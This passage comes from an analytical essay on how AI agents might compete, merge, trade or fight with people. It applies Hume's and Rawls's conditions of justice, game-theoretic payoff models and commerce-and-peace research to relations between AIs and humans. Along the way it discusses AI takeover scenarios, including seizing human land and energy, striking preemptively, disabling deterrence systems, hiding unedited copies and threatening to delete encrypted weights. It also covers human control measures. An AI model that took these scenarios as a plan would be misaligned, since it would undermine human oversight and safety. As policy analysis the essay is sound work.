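| A mill and the bakery it supplies | $8 | $6 | 2 | 4 |
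| Two rival bakeries | $2 | $6 | 8 | 4 |

The two mergers produce firms with the same price, the same profit and equally little internal conflict. But customers gain from the first because it removes one of two markups, and lose from the second because it removes their alternative. Agents that can merge easily would do more of both, and a rule against all cooperation among them would also block the kind that helps customers. Li and colleagues made a similar distinction, counting agreements to fix retail prices as collusion but not joint orders that let small businesses meet a supplier's minimum.

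Cooperation between rivals can also protect outsiders from an arms race. Shulman suggests that two distrustful powers could enforce an arms treaty with joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side. Any inspector could report a violation, but only in a public message too short to hide a code. Afterwards the inspectors would be reset to their saved states, so neither side would learn the other's secrets. He writes that such methods, used on a larger scale, could lead to a singleton, which might uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

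A merged agent has no built-in reason to care which of these it supports. Its weighted sum includes only its members' aims, so if A and B's data centre keeps the neighbours awake, that matters only as far as A or B already cares about them. Millidge is more hopeful, arguing that a merged mind must offer values broad enough to attract new members, much as liberal societies grew by letting people with different beliefs work together. That gives it a reason to accommodate anyone whose membership would be useful to it. Humans may have little to offer, and Millidge suggests they connect their brains to the machines and join.

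## Hume's conditions for justice among unequal minds

Two bakeries can compete fairly only if neither burns down the other's shop, customers pay for what they take, and millers deliver the flour they promised. The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that rules protecting property and promises exist because of particular facts about people, and would lapse if those facts changed. His view raises the question of whether the rules would hold in competition with AIs that are much stronger than people or need nothing from them.

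In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume described how rules of property begin. Nobody can steal a person's peace of mind, and nobody gains by taking away her health, but anyone can carry off her grain, and there isn't enough grain for everybody. Each person comes to see that she does better by leaving other people's grain alone, as long as they leave hers alone. They need no formal agreement, just as two men can row a boat together without exchanging promises.

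Promises solve a similar problem. Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, retells Hume's example of two farmers who need each other's help with the harvest. One crop will be ripe tomorrow and the other next week. The farmer with the later crop won't help tomorrow, because the other will have no reason to return the favour once his own crop is in. Both lose unless they live among people who keep their promises.

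In *Of Justice*, part of his later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume tested this account by changing one fact at a time. By "justice" he mostly meant respect for property and promises, rather than fair shares of wealth. He argued that justice would become useless, and so lose its force, if goods were unlimited or desperately short, if people were perfectly generous or utterly ruthless, if they didn't need each other, or if some were helpless.

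### Plenty and famine

If nature supplied everything people wanted, nobody would bother with property. Hume pointed out that people already don't claim air as property, and that in a country with plenty of land but little water, people might own the water but not the land. An AI economy might similarly give away advice and designs, which cost almost nothing to copy, but keep strict property rights in electricity and chips.

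Abundance may not last among agents that can copy themselves. Suppose a power station produces 1,000 units of energy a day for 100 AIs that need 2 units each. They use 200 units and have no reason to divide up the rest. If every AI makes one copy a day, there are 800 after three days, and they need 1,600 units. A station ten times as large would postpone the shortage by only three days.

Hume thought that the rules of property also lapse in a desperate shortage. After a shipwreck, survivors grab whatever will save them without asking who owns it. He took the number of survivors as given, but AIs could prevent a shortage by limiting how many copies of themselves they make. They would have to agree on the limit before a shortage took away their reason to follow rules.

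A shortage that kills people may only inconvenience AIs, because an AI without power can stop and later resume from a saved file. So in an economy shared with independent AIs, people could be desperate enough that Hume would excuse them for seizing energy, while the AIs still had good reason to defend their property. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) note that data centres draw on the same resources as people, but doubt that this would make AIs and people depend on each other the way people now depend on one another.

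AI delegates face whatever scarcity their principals face. Even very rich principals will sometimes want the same house by the sea, so their delegates will still need rules about who owns it.

### Second selves and ruffians

Hume also imagined people who cared about others as much as about themselves. Each would be "a second self" to everyone else, and nobody would need fences or contracts. He thought close families come near to this. Copies of an AI that share one aim could come nearer still, since it would make no difference to that aim which copy used an oven.

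Even perfectly generous agents would still need rules to coordinate, such as a timetable. Cruise mentions the argument that two people who each insist on helping the other at their own expense will get in each other's way. He doubts that following such rules is a matter of justice, since it doesn't seem to take any virtue. The American philosopher John Rawls, who popularised the name "circumstances of justice" for Hume's conditions, replaced the condition of limited generosity with the condition that people have different and often conflicting interests.

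Generosity within a group may not help outsiders. In the *Treatise*, Hume observed that love of family hinders a large society almost as much as selfishness does, because each family favours its own members. A thousand AI copies devoted to one another are like a very large family. Although they need no property among themselves, outsiders need protection from them. If AIs dealt only with one another, justice would therefore matter mostly between groups of copies. But an AI that acts for a person is supposed to be a second self to that person alone, so it inherits that person's conflicts with everyone else.

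At the other extreme, Hume described a good man who falls among ruffians, far from any government. The man may take anyone's sword to arm himself, because respecting property would no longer make him or anyone else safer. An honest AI agent could be in a similar position among agents that break truces, as some did in the vending-machine tests.

This excuse is easy to abuse, because an agent that wants to break a rule can always claim its rivals are ruffians. Hume's example is also set outside the reach of the law. In an ordinary economy, courts can hold a delegate's principal responsible, but AIs that dealt only with one another would have to create their own courts.

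### Beings that need nobody

Hume imagined a self-sufficient being that could survive and reproduce without help. It would always put itself first, because it would gain nothing by restraining itself. Hume thought it would be as incapable of justice as of conversation.

No existing AI is close to being self-sufficient, because models depend on people to make chips, run power stations and repair cables. But copying could replace much of what people get from living together. In the *Treatise*, Hume listed three benefits of society: combined strength, specialisation, and help after accidents. A group of copies could work together, train some members for particular jobs, and restart lost members from saved files. If the group also controlled enough robots, factories and power stations, it would be as self-sufficient as Hume's solitary being, even with a million members. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar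 recall Aristotle's remark that gods don't need to live in a city, and ask whether the same could be true of artificial persons.

Hume's solitary beings have no contact with each other, but self-sufficient AIs on one planet might want the same land or sunlight. Even with nothing to sell each other, two of them could gain from agreeing on a border if each could do the other serious damage. For equally strong AIs, the benefit of avoiding war might be enough to support rules about property. Whether it would support such rules between AIs and people would depend on how much harm people could still do.

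### The powerless species

Hume's most controversial example is a species of rational creatures who live among people but are much weaker in body and mind. The creatures can't resist people or make anybody suffer for mistreating them. Hume concluded that "the laws of humanity" would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them no justice. The creatures would have no property rights, and "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". He thought such relations couldn't count as a society, because a society requires some equality.

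Hume thought people plainly stand in this position towards animals, but he was more critical of two human cases. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing", and so to abandon justice and even humanity. He called men's denial of property to women a "severe tyranny", though he thought women could usually break it through charm and persuasion. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that the *Treatise* had not made equality a condition of justice, and argues that Hume added it because he had been thinking about relations between men and women.

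Rawls's version of Hume's conditions has a different threshold. In the passage that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote, he describes many people living at the same time in the same territory, with moderately scarce resources and similar enough abilities that "no one among them can dominate the rest". Everyone is vulnerable to attack, and others can block anyone's plans by joining forces. An AI that could defeat any single rival, but not a coalition, would meet Rawls's condition. If people could damage an AI but never stop it, their situation would meet Hume's condition but probably not Rawls's.

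At present, AIs are closer than people to the position of Hume's powerless species, since developers can retrain or delete them without their consent. People would be in that position only if they lost every means of retaliating against AIs that mistreated them. People can still cut a data centre's power cable, for example, though that could change if AIs guarded and repaired their own equipment.

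People who rely on delegates could lose some of this power without noticing. A person can't make somebody feel the effects of her resentment unless she knows that she has something to resent. People with the weaker model in Anthropic's office market did not seem to notice that they got worse deals.

Equality might also be unstable among AIs. A person can be in only one place at a time, which limits how far one person can get ahead. An AI that gets ahead could run extra copies of itself and use them to acquire still more chips. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave open whether an AI that can easily copy itself would be roughly equal to a person in Rawls's sense, even if each copy were no more capable than a person.

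### What the strong owe the weak

Cruise reports that Brian Barry, Martha Nussbaum and other philosophers object to Hume's view because one purpose of justice is to protect the weak from the strong, so great inequality makes justice more urgent. Allen Buchanan worried that if justice covered only people who can contribute something, others could use those who can't in experiments on pain, or bronze them as statues.

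Kantian writers reject Hume's starting point. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote Kant's view that rational autonomy, the ability to govern oneself by reason, gives dignity to "every rational nature". Hume's creatures are rational, so on this view they would have full moral standing however weak they were, and so would people among much stronger AIs. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, argues that people should also treat all sentient animals as ends in themselves.

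Suppose a baker lends her neighbour 100 loaves, and he then acquires an army. He no longer has anything to fear from her, so he has lost one reason to repay. But most people would say he still owes her the bread.

When Hume calls the rules of justice "useless", he does not distinguish their use to the strong from their use to the weak. The rules would be useless to the strong, who suffer no "inconvenience" from ignoring them, but extremely useful to the weak. Since Hume held that justice comes entirely from its usefulness to the public, his conclusion follows only if the powerless creatures are not part of the public, which his critics deny.

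Cruise defends Hume by arguing that justice requires interdependence rather than equal strength. Hume's other conditions each lie between two extremes, such as abundance and famine. For this condition, the extremes are complete dependence on others, as with the powerless species, and complete independence, as with the solitary being. Justice applies in between, where people need one another and can hold one another to account. On this view, a tyrant who lives off his subjects' labour would owe them justice, which answers part of Barry's objection.

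This defence helps people less when the strong no longer need them. If AIs can replace a woman's work cheaply, they lose almost nothing when she stops working. They might still depend on her a little, but hardly enough to protect her.

Future generations raise the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a permanent imbalance of power, since living people can harm later generations without retaliation. Cruise accepts that people's duties to future generations are not duties of justice, though they may be strict. Brandstedt (2015), in *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice*, also keeps the idea that justice depends on circumstances, even though that idea seems at first to rule out justice between generations. Yet many people would call it unjust, not merely unkind, to poison a river that their great-grandchildren will need.

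Baier offers a more charitable reading of Hume. If the strong make rules to serve themselves, the weak can't rely on those rules for protection, but the strong may still choose to include the weak. Adults give children legal rights even though children don't make laws. People could likewise have rights in a society run by AIs, if the AIs wanted them to.

If justice doesn't apply, the weak must rely on the humanity of the strong. Cruise explains that, for Hume, people have a duty to do something if, judging impartially, they would disapprove of not doing it. By this test, torturing a helpless creature is wrong even if it isn't unjust.

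Zagorac (2015) argues in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* that this protection is too weak. People can sympathise with any creature that feels, but they mostly act on that sympathy to help those close to them. Hume thought that parents must care for their children and that the rich should help people in need, but he treated most other kind acts as admirable rather than compulsory. The powerless creatures also have no rights, so they can only ask for kindness.

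People would have even less security among much stronger AIs. Hume thought that humane feeling was part of human nature and that almost nobody lacked it, but an AI might have none unless its developers managed to train it to care. A mild preference for human happiness might not be enough if keeping people alive took much more energy than running AIs.

Developers might instead try to build AIs that respect justice whether or not they gain from it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar follow Rawls in describing a sense of justice as the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and to be moved to act on them. An AI with this ability would have a reason to treat weaker beings justly even if they could never retaliate. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think current language models can analyse moral questions well but don't yet act on their answers consistently.

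### Contracts between people and AIs

Recent work applies contract theories to AI in different ways. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff use five theories, from Hobbes to Nozick, to assess governments' use of AI. They treat AI as a tool of government, and the contract is still among people. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes contract theory as a guide to how AI systems with limited resources should behave in complicated social situations.

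Other proposals give AIs a status of their own. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society can confer when this is useful, for instance to make somebody accountable or to prevent conflict. *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) is closer to Hume. It argues that AIs that can threaten or bargain should have limited rights for the sake of human safety, whatever their moral status. But if the ability to threaten were the only basis for rights, people would lose theirs once they could no longer threaten anybody.

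Howells-Whitaker and Lazar avoid this result by separating who counts as a person from who has power. In Rawls's later work, counting as a person requires a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue an idea of a good life. They argue that neither requires consciousness, so future AIs could qualify, although current ones do not. AIs that qualified would be free and equal members of society, like humans, even if Rawls's circumstances of justice no longer held.

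Rawls derived his principles by imagining people who choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. Someone who might turn out to be either a person or an AI would have good reason to protect whichever was weaker. The thought experiment therefore makes the parties equal even if they aren't in real life, though it can't make the stronger side accept the result. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also doubt that people could imagine an AI's position well enough to choose for it. An AI trained on vast amounts of human writing might find the human position easier to understand.

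They suspect that existing principles of justice won't fit a society of people and AIs. They suggest going back to deeper convictions about fairness, freedom and equality, and working out what these require in such a society. They leave open whether people and AIs should share one constitution or live under two, somewhat like separate nations.

### Keeping either side from dominating

*Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan, 2022) considers AIs that understand morality much as people do. They would probably be persons with a claim to similar rights, but they would also share human selfishness and weakness of will, and would be tempted to take control if they were far more capable than people. Off switches and built-in restrictions would give people a power over the AIs that people would be tempted to abuse. Programming the AIs never to object would make them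 "thought-slaves".

The "new control problem" is to ensure that people and human-like AIs have a just amount of control over each other, so that neither dominates. Arvan thinks that this requires Hume's and Rawls's circumstances of justice. In his view, tyrants have tended to fall in the long run because no human being is vastly more capable than all the others. A tyrant without that limit might rule for ever. He considers four remedies and finds a problem with each:

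- **Moral enhancement.** Implants could make both people and AIs treat each other fairly. But attempts to correct moral failings can make other failings worse. Most people would probably refuse the implants, and AIs might deserve the same choice.
- **Limits on AIs.** Developers could restrict how intelligent AIs become, or confine them to controlled environments. But it may be unjust to decide what abilities another person can have.
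- **Enhancing people.** People could try to increase their own abilities to match those of AIs. This would probably start an arms race.
- **Surveillance.** People could monitor everything the AIs do. But mass surveillance may be unjust whether its targets are people or AIs.

Arvan's objections to limits and surveillance concern what people owe to AIs they can still control. These objections make sense only if the strong can owe justice to the weak. His argument therefore fits the view that inequality removes the incentive to be just but not the obligation.

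Copying creates further problems for two of the remedies. A cap on each AI's intelligence wouldn't stop it from running a thousand copies of itself, so developers would have to limit copies or chips as well. And greatly improving a person's memory wouldn't let them copy themselves as an AI can.

AIs with no desire to dominate anyone might not need equals to restrain them, but Arvan is wary of trying to build AIs that are morally better than people. People disagree about what "better" means, and an AI that some admired as perfectly impartial could strike others as a dangerous zealot.

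## Trade and mutual dependence as restraints on conflict

Hume imagined creatures too weak to resist people, but he didn't ask whether people might gain more from trading with them than from robbing them. A baker who will need flour again next week has a reason not to rob the miller, even if the miller is too weak to stop him. AIs much stronger than people might have the same reason not to rob them.

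### Gentle manners and costly wars

In the eighteenth century, several European writers argued that trade makes people and nations more peaceful, a thesis historians call *doux commerce*, or "gentle commerce". Its best-known defender, Montesquieu, claimed in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that trade improves character by curing prejudice and softening manners. He claimed separately that nations that trade with each other have more to lose from war, because they come to depend on each other.

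The economist Albert Hirschman told the history of these ideas in *The Passions and the Interests* (1977). Many of the thinkers who developed them hoped that a steady interest in making money would restrain rulers' more violent passions. Montesquieu's example was the bill of exchange, a document that let merchants move their wealth abroad before a king could seize it. Kings then had more to gain from governing well than from robbing merchants.

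The claim that trade improves character relies on habit. A shopkeeper who is polite to strangers for thirty years may become a politer person. Most AI models don't change in this way, because their weights stay fixed while they work, and a year of trading leaves only notes in an agent's memory. A simulated year in business did not make all the vending-machine agents honest. Developers could train a model to deal honestly and then copy it, which would spread honesty much faster than trade did, but that depends on what they reward in training.

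The claim about cost needs much less. It applies to anything that has goals and could lose something it values in a fight.

### What trade has done for states

Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) studied military conflicts between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000 in *Make Trade Not War?*. In their model, wars start when bluffing causes negotiations to fail. Each government knows more about its own army than its rival does, so it can exaggerate its strength to win concessions. Negotiations fail less often when the two countries would lose more by fighting.

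Trade between the two countries raises that loss, but trade with everybody else reduces it. A country that buys all its oil from a neighbour would lose its whole supply by fighting that neighbour, while a country with ten suppliers would lose only part of it. Martin and colleagues found both effects in the data. A VoxEU summary of the study compares having many trading partners to insurance, which weakens the incentive to make concessions. Martin and colleagues estimate that the growth of both kinds of trade since 1970 raised the probability of conflict by around 20% for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, and made little difference to countries further apart.

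Other studies link trade to peace. The Cato Institute mentions research in which openness to world trade made conflict less likely, perhaps because countries prefer to do business with peaceful partners. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, cite a survey that counted about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. They also cite an experiment that gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks, which made them more likely to vote for peace. Their attitudes may have changed, or they may have wanted to protect their money.

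If the insurance effect is real, people can't count on AIs needing them, because an AI that can buy repairs and electricity from other AIs would lose little from a conflict with people.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that expectations about future trade matter more than the current amount of trade. Snyder (2015), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, explains that Copeland was trying to settle an old dispute between liberals, who say that dependence makes war costly, and realists, who say that it makes a state vulnerable, so the state may seize what it needs. Copeland argues that dependence keeps the peace while a state expects trade to continue, and encourages war when it expects to lose that trade. Japan tried to make peace with the United States until 1941, when an American embargo pushed its leaders towards conquest. According to Responsible Statecraft, Copeland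 found that economic dependence played a moderate to strong causal role in 30 of 40 historical periods, though that count depends on how he read each case.

Copeland's reasoning implies that a government planning to cut off independent AIs' chips and electricity could provoke the attack it feared. People who live by selling their labour could also have a motive to attack, as Japan did, if they expected AIs to stop buying it.

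### Turning a conflict into a market

Salib and Goldstein, two of the three people who proposed the A-corp, model a conflict between humanity and AIs that have different goals. Under present law the AIs are property, and the police and courts will support an owner who wants to retrain or delete them. Each side can either attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. The model gives these payoffs:

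| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. A contract not to fight wouldn't help because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, if one side broke it and won, the other side would no longer be around to sue.

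Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might not help either, because it takes from people whatever it gives to AIs. For the right to keep the peace in the model, AIs must get more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and people must get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. Both conditions can be met if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is 3,999. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later.

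Small contracts are different because courts can enforce them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side if both keep it. If one side breaks it, a court awards damages and both end up with 2, so neither gains by cheating. AIs would need the right to own property, or somebody could take what they had earned. They would also need the right to sue anyone who harmed them. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portugal, where the Inquisition often pursued rich merchants and took its victims' assets, so foreign merchants became reluctant to do business there.

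A deal worth 3 looks trivial beside a victory worth 5,000, but the two sides can make deals indefinitely. After 1,667 deals, each has earned 5,001. The payoffs then look like this:

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs trade** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, but still does best to attack if it expects an attack. It therefore has to guess what the other will do, and a small advantage from trade isn't enough to make trading safe. Suppose trade would bring each side 5,001 in total. Compared with attacking, an AI that trades gains 1 if people were going to trade but loses 1,000 if they were about to attack, so it should trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure that they will trade. That threshold falls to 50% if trade would bring 6,000, and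 to about 17% if it would bring 10,000.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could reassure AIs by granting these rights early, while AIs are still weak enough to exploit. Giving up the chance to exploit them would show that people intended to keep trading.

The model also leaves out that most agents care less about the distant future. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally just increase the number of deals needed. But if an agent values each deal 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000 (3 divided by 0.001), which is not enough. With these payoffs, the drop in value from one deal to the next must be less than 0.06%. That is easy for an agent that makes a deal every minute, but very hard for one that makes a deal once a year. The payoffs are only illustrative, so this is a reason to ask how quickly trade would bring gains,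 not a reason to reject the argument.

The argument that trade restrains conflict applies only to AIs of moderate power. People can control weaker AIs without offering them anything, and an AI that could win a war with almost no losses might not care about the gains from trade.

### What a person can sell to an AI

Trade can prevent conflict only if people still have something to sell. The usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than a trading partner would, even if the partner is better at making everything. Suppose an AI and a person can each spend an hour making either chips or meals. The AI has promised meals to its customers and wants as many chips as possible for itself.

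| | Chips in an hour | Meals in an hour | Chips forgone per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| **Person** | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The AI is better than the person at making both meals and chips, but it makes one fewer chip for each meal it cooks. If she cooks five meals for it in an hour, it can make five more chips. She could have made one chip in that hour, so she will cook for any payment above one chip. The AI therefore gains at most four chips from trade for each hour she works.

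Now suppose the land that feeds and houses her could support another copy of the AI. Seizing the land would bring in 100 chips an hour, 96 more than trading with her. Even if the AI lost 96,000 chips in the fight, it would recover them in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain more by trading than by ignoring each other, but it doesn't rule out one side gaining even more by replacing the other.

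Salib and Goldstein argue that whether AIs do better to trade with people or take their resources depends on what the AIs are short of. If they are short of energy or land, which people also need, they gain more by taking it. If they are short of chips, taking people's land gains them nothing, because they have no spare chips to run there. They would do better to let people handle any work that would otherwise use up chips. Salib and Goldstein add that a powerful AI short of energy might build fusion reactors, after which it would be short of chips again.

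That may be too hopeful, since new copies could soon use up the extra chips and energy. Land and sunlight, which people also need, would then probably stay scarce.

Salib and Goldstein also argue that trade can become more valuable as AIs become more capable, because their time becomes worth more. In the example, this is true if the AI becomes ten times better at making chips and no better at cooking. Cooking a meal then means making 10 fewer chips, and an hour of her cooking saves the AI up to 49 chips. But her land could then produce 1,000 chips an hour, which is still about twenty times as much.

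In episode 44 of AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety, the host Daniel Filan raised a more ordinary problem, that an AI might find it too much trouble to explain a job to a person. Even sweeping around its computers could be difficult if some parts were safe to touch with one kind of broom and not another. In the original example, if the AI spent more than 2.4 minutes an hour instructing the worker and checking her work, it would give up over 4 chips, so it wouldn't hire her. Salib agreed that this overhead could prevent trade, and that wages could fall too low to live on even if trade continued.

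Salib's example of restraint is American trade with Guatemala. The United States could seize the country's resources without much military difficulty, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead because even an easy war costs something. The example applies less well to AI, because an American army that took the plantations would still need Guatemalans to pick the coffee, while an AI could replace the workers with robots and copies of itself.

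### When a gain isn't enough

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reaches an even gloomier result, in which agents may refuse to trade even though both would get better value from each other's products. In its model, two agents have a fixed amount of money between them. Each chooses what shares of its money to spend on the other's products and on its own, and keeps the money it spends on its own. The shares never change, and each agent cares only about its long-run average benefit.

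Suppose an AI gets 10 units of benefit from each dollar it spends on its own work and 15 from each dollar it spends on a person's work. The person spends all her money on the AI. If the AI also spends everything on her, each ends up with half the money, so the AI gets 7.5 units for every dollar in the economy. If it spends almost nothing on her, it ends up with nearly all the money and gets almost 10. The AI would prefer to buy her work only if it were worth at least 20 units per dollar.

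The two agents trade only if each can at least double the benefit it gets from a dollar. Even if both could gain tenfold, they might never start trading. An agent that buys from a partner who buys nothing in return eventually runs out of money.

Cai and colleagues also consider two powerful AIs and two people, and assume that every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either person. In every equilibrium, the AIs then buy only from AIs and the people only from people.

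These results depend heavily on the assumption that a dollar always buys the same benefit. In an ordinary market, a person whose work is worth less can charge less, which is how comparative advantage leads to trade. People also often trade for gains far smaller than double. The model is more convincing about a narrower danger, that AIs might earn money from people and spend it only among themselves.

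### Dealing with the same partner again

Courts may be too weak to enforce contracts against powerful AIs, but trade can survive without courts if the traders expect to meet again. Suppose each deal has the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma between two programs. Each trader gets 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the honest trader gets nothing. Suppose also that each trader deals honestly until the other cheats, then cheats in every later deal.

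As with undercutting in a price-fixing market, cheating pays today (a gain of 2) and costs something in every later round (a loss of 2). Let δ be the weight a trader puts on the next round compared with this one. Write T for the temptation to cheat (5), R for the reward of honesty (3) and P for the punishment (1). Honesty is worthwhile if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

which is 2/4, or 0.5.

The weight includes the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose a trader values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, but has only a 50% chance of still being in business. Its weight is 0.45, so it cheats. An AI that valued next year's profit the same way but was 99% likely to survive would have a weight of 0.89 and deal honestly. Long life can therefore support honest trade, provided the agent keeps its identity and reputation. An AI instance created for a single task has no next round, although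 its owner may.

All this assumes that a cheated partner survives to retaliate. If one trader can eliminate the other, it escapes the punishment and may also take over the partner's resources. If those resources bring in E each round, the condition becomes δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − E). With E at 2, the necessary weight on the future rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. With E at 3 or more, no weight is high enough. In the chip example, the AI would get 100 an hour by replacing her, compared with at most 4 by trading.

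Patience then makes conflict more likely. An AI that expected to shut down next week wouldn't spend 96,000 chips on a fight if making up the loss took six weeks, but one that expected to keep running for a thousand years might.

Repeated dealing also breaks down if everyone knows when it will end. Nobody has a reason to be honest in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the present. On AXRP, Salib accepted that both sides would probably start fighting now if they could predict a near date when people would have nothing left to sell. Peace therefore requires that such a date not be obvious.

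### Promises that become too expensive to keep

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight, since war destroys things they could have shared. Suppose people and AIs are dividing 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 20, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so war is worth 40 to each on average. Any division that gives both sides more than 40 is better for both than war.

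One of Fearon's answers was the commitment problem, in which a deal can fail because one side can't be trusted to keep it later. Suppose the AIs will soon have a 90% chance of winning a war. War will then be worth 72 to them and 8 to people. If the AIs have promised to share equally, they will be tempted to break the promise, because their share is worth only 50. People can't count on keeping more than 28 in the long run, while fighting now is worth 40 to them. So people may attack first, even though the AIs sincerely mean to share. The AIs can work this out too, and may attack before people do.

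Trade can solve the problem if it creates enough wealth. Suppose that peaceful trade raised the total from 100 to 150, and that a war would still leave only 80. Both sides would do better with a split of 100 for the AIs and 50 for people than with war, even after the AIs became stronger. But the AIs could still demand a larger share, because people could expect only 8 from a war and would be better off accepting anything above that.

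One of two other remedies Salib and Goldstein propose is to limit how fast AIs gain power. They would deny AIs any right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their abilities secret, and would make AIs' other rights depend on obeying these limits. Penalties would be based on how much a violation helped an AI become ungovernable, because some violations, such as secretly buying chips, might harm nobody at the time.

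The other remedy is to keep war destructive. People could build a system that would cripple chip production if AIs seized power. If war destroyed 60 of the 100 units instead of 20, it would be worth only 36 to AIs with a 90% chance of winning, so they could leave people with as much as 64 and be no worse off than if they fought. A system like this could go off by accident, and it would fail if AIs learned to disable it.

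AIs may be able to make more credible promises than states can. A parliament can't stop a later one from repealing its laws, but an AI could perhaps edit its own values so that it wanted to keep a treaty, and let an inspector verify the change. Agents that can read each other's code might already trust each other on that basis. But people can't yet read a model's values reliably, and an AI that can edit its values once may be able to change them back, or might have a hidden copy that was never edited. AIs would have just as much trouble trusting people, since nobody can inspect the values of an electorate.

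People could rely on an AI's pledge without knowing its intentions if they had a way to enforce it. For example, the AI could run only in data centres whose power supply people controlled, so that they could shut it down if it broke its word. It would have to make the pledge while people were still strong enough to enforce it.

### Trade among AIs

When AIs trade on behalf of principals, those principals depend on each other much as people do now. When independent AIs trade with each other, none of them is necessarily far weaker than the rest, so their trade might last longer than trade between AIs and people.

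Even if AI agents can copy each other's skills until they are identical, they can still gain from specialising and trading. Suppose two AIs each have 100 hours a month and need equal numbers of chips and turbines. Setting up to make either product takes 40 hours a month, and each item then takes an hour. An AI that makes both spends 80 hours setting up, which leaves time for 10 chips and 10 turbines. If one makes 60 chips, the other makes 60 turbines and they exchange half, each has 30 chips and 30 turbines.

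This is a strong reason to trade but a weaker reason to stay independent, because a single owner of both factories would get the same output. Two AIs of similar strength might prefer trade to a destructive war, or they might merge. If one grew much stronger, it could seize the other's factory and run it with copies of itself.

Special knowledge protects an AI from attack less than it protects a person. Invaders have a reason to spare a surgeon, since killing her would destroy her skill, but they can copy an AI's skill once they capture its weights. An AI with valuable knowledge might therefore keep its weights encrypted and threaten to delete them if anyone attacked.

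Peace among AIs would protect people from wars that could accidentally destroy cities and power stations. But the more AIs could buy from each other, the less they would need people, and the less they would lose from a conflict with people.

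## What competition selects for, and whether good values survive it

If AIs remained at peace with one another, they could compete for centuries, and the competition would gradually change who the competitors were. Agents that win more resources can run more copies of themselves, so later agents will tend to resemble earlier winners. A market might serve people well for years while the share of traders that care about people shrinks.

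### Small advantages over many generations

Suppose 1% of the agents in an economy belong to a type that grows 1% faster per generation than all the others. The ratio of this type to the others starts at 1 to 99 and rises by 1% each generation, so the type makes up half the population after ln 99 / ln 1.01, or about 460, generations.

With human generations of 25 years, the type would take about 11,500 years to reach half the population, roughly as long as people have farmed. Agents that produced a new generation every day would reach that point in about 15 months, and after another 15 months the type would make up 99% of the population. With a 10% advantage, it would reach half in 48 days.

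Selection can happen without any agent changing its mind or attacking another. It requires only that agents differ, pass their differences on to their copies or successors, and grow at different rates because of those differences. There is nothing to select among in a population of exact copies, but retraining and separate memories soon make the copies differ.

Which traits spread among AI agents depends on who decides how many copies of each to run. At present, developers and customers decide, so a model spreads if people want to use it, much as friendly dogs spread because people chose to breed them. This selects for helpfulness, and perhaps for flattery. If independent agents bought their own chips, the agents best at getting chips would spread, whether or not people wanted to use them.

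### The pessimistic case

Bostrom gave an early version of the worry in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He imagined a society of emulations in which some spend part of their income on humour, music and parties, while others spend everything on making more copies of themselves. If fun slows growth by 1% a generation, the emulations that have fun eventually become rare. Play and art may once have helped people show off their health or skill, but software could prove its abilities by taking a test.

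He also described a stranger possibility, in which emulations replace parts of their own minds with standard modules that work better, until the economy is full of complicated activity and nobody in it is conscious.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, named such traps after an ancient god to whom people supposedly sacrificed their children. In the passage that *Notes From Moloch* reproduces, someone gains an advantage by giving up something everyone values. The others then have to give it up too or lose. Eventually everyone is equally competitive again, "but the sacrificed value is gone forever".

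One of Alexander's examples is a pesticide that raises coffee growers' yields but makes their customers sick. Until customers find out, growers who refuse to use it will lose business. *Moloch*, a forum post that discusses this example, asks whether winning takes only one quality or some of several. Candidates who can win an election on appearance alone don't need sensible policies, but if some voters insist on them, every winner will need at least a few. So competition doesn't always eliminate every quality but one.

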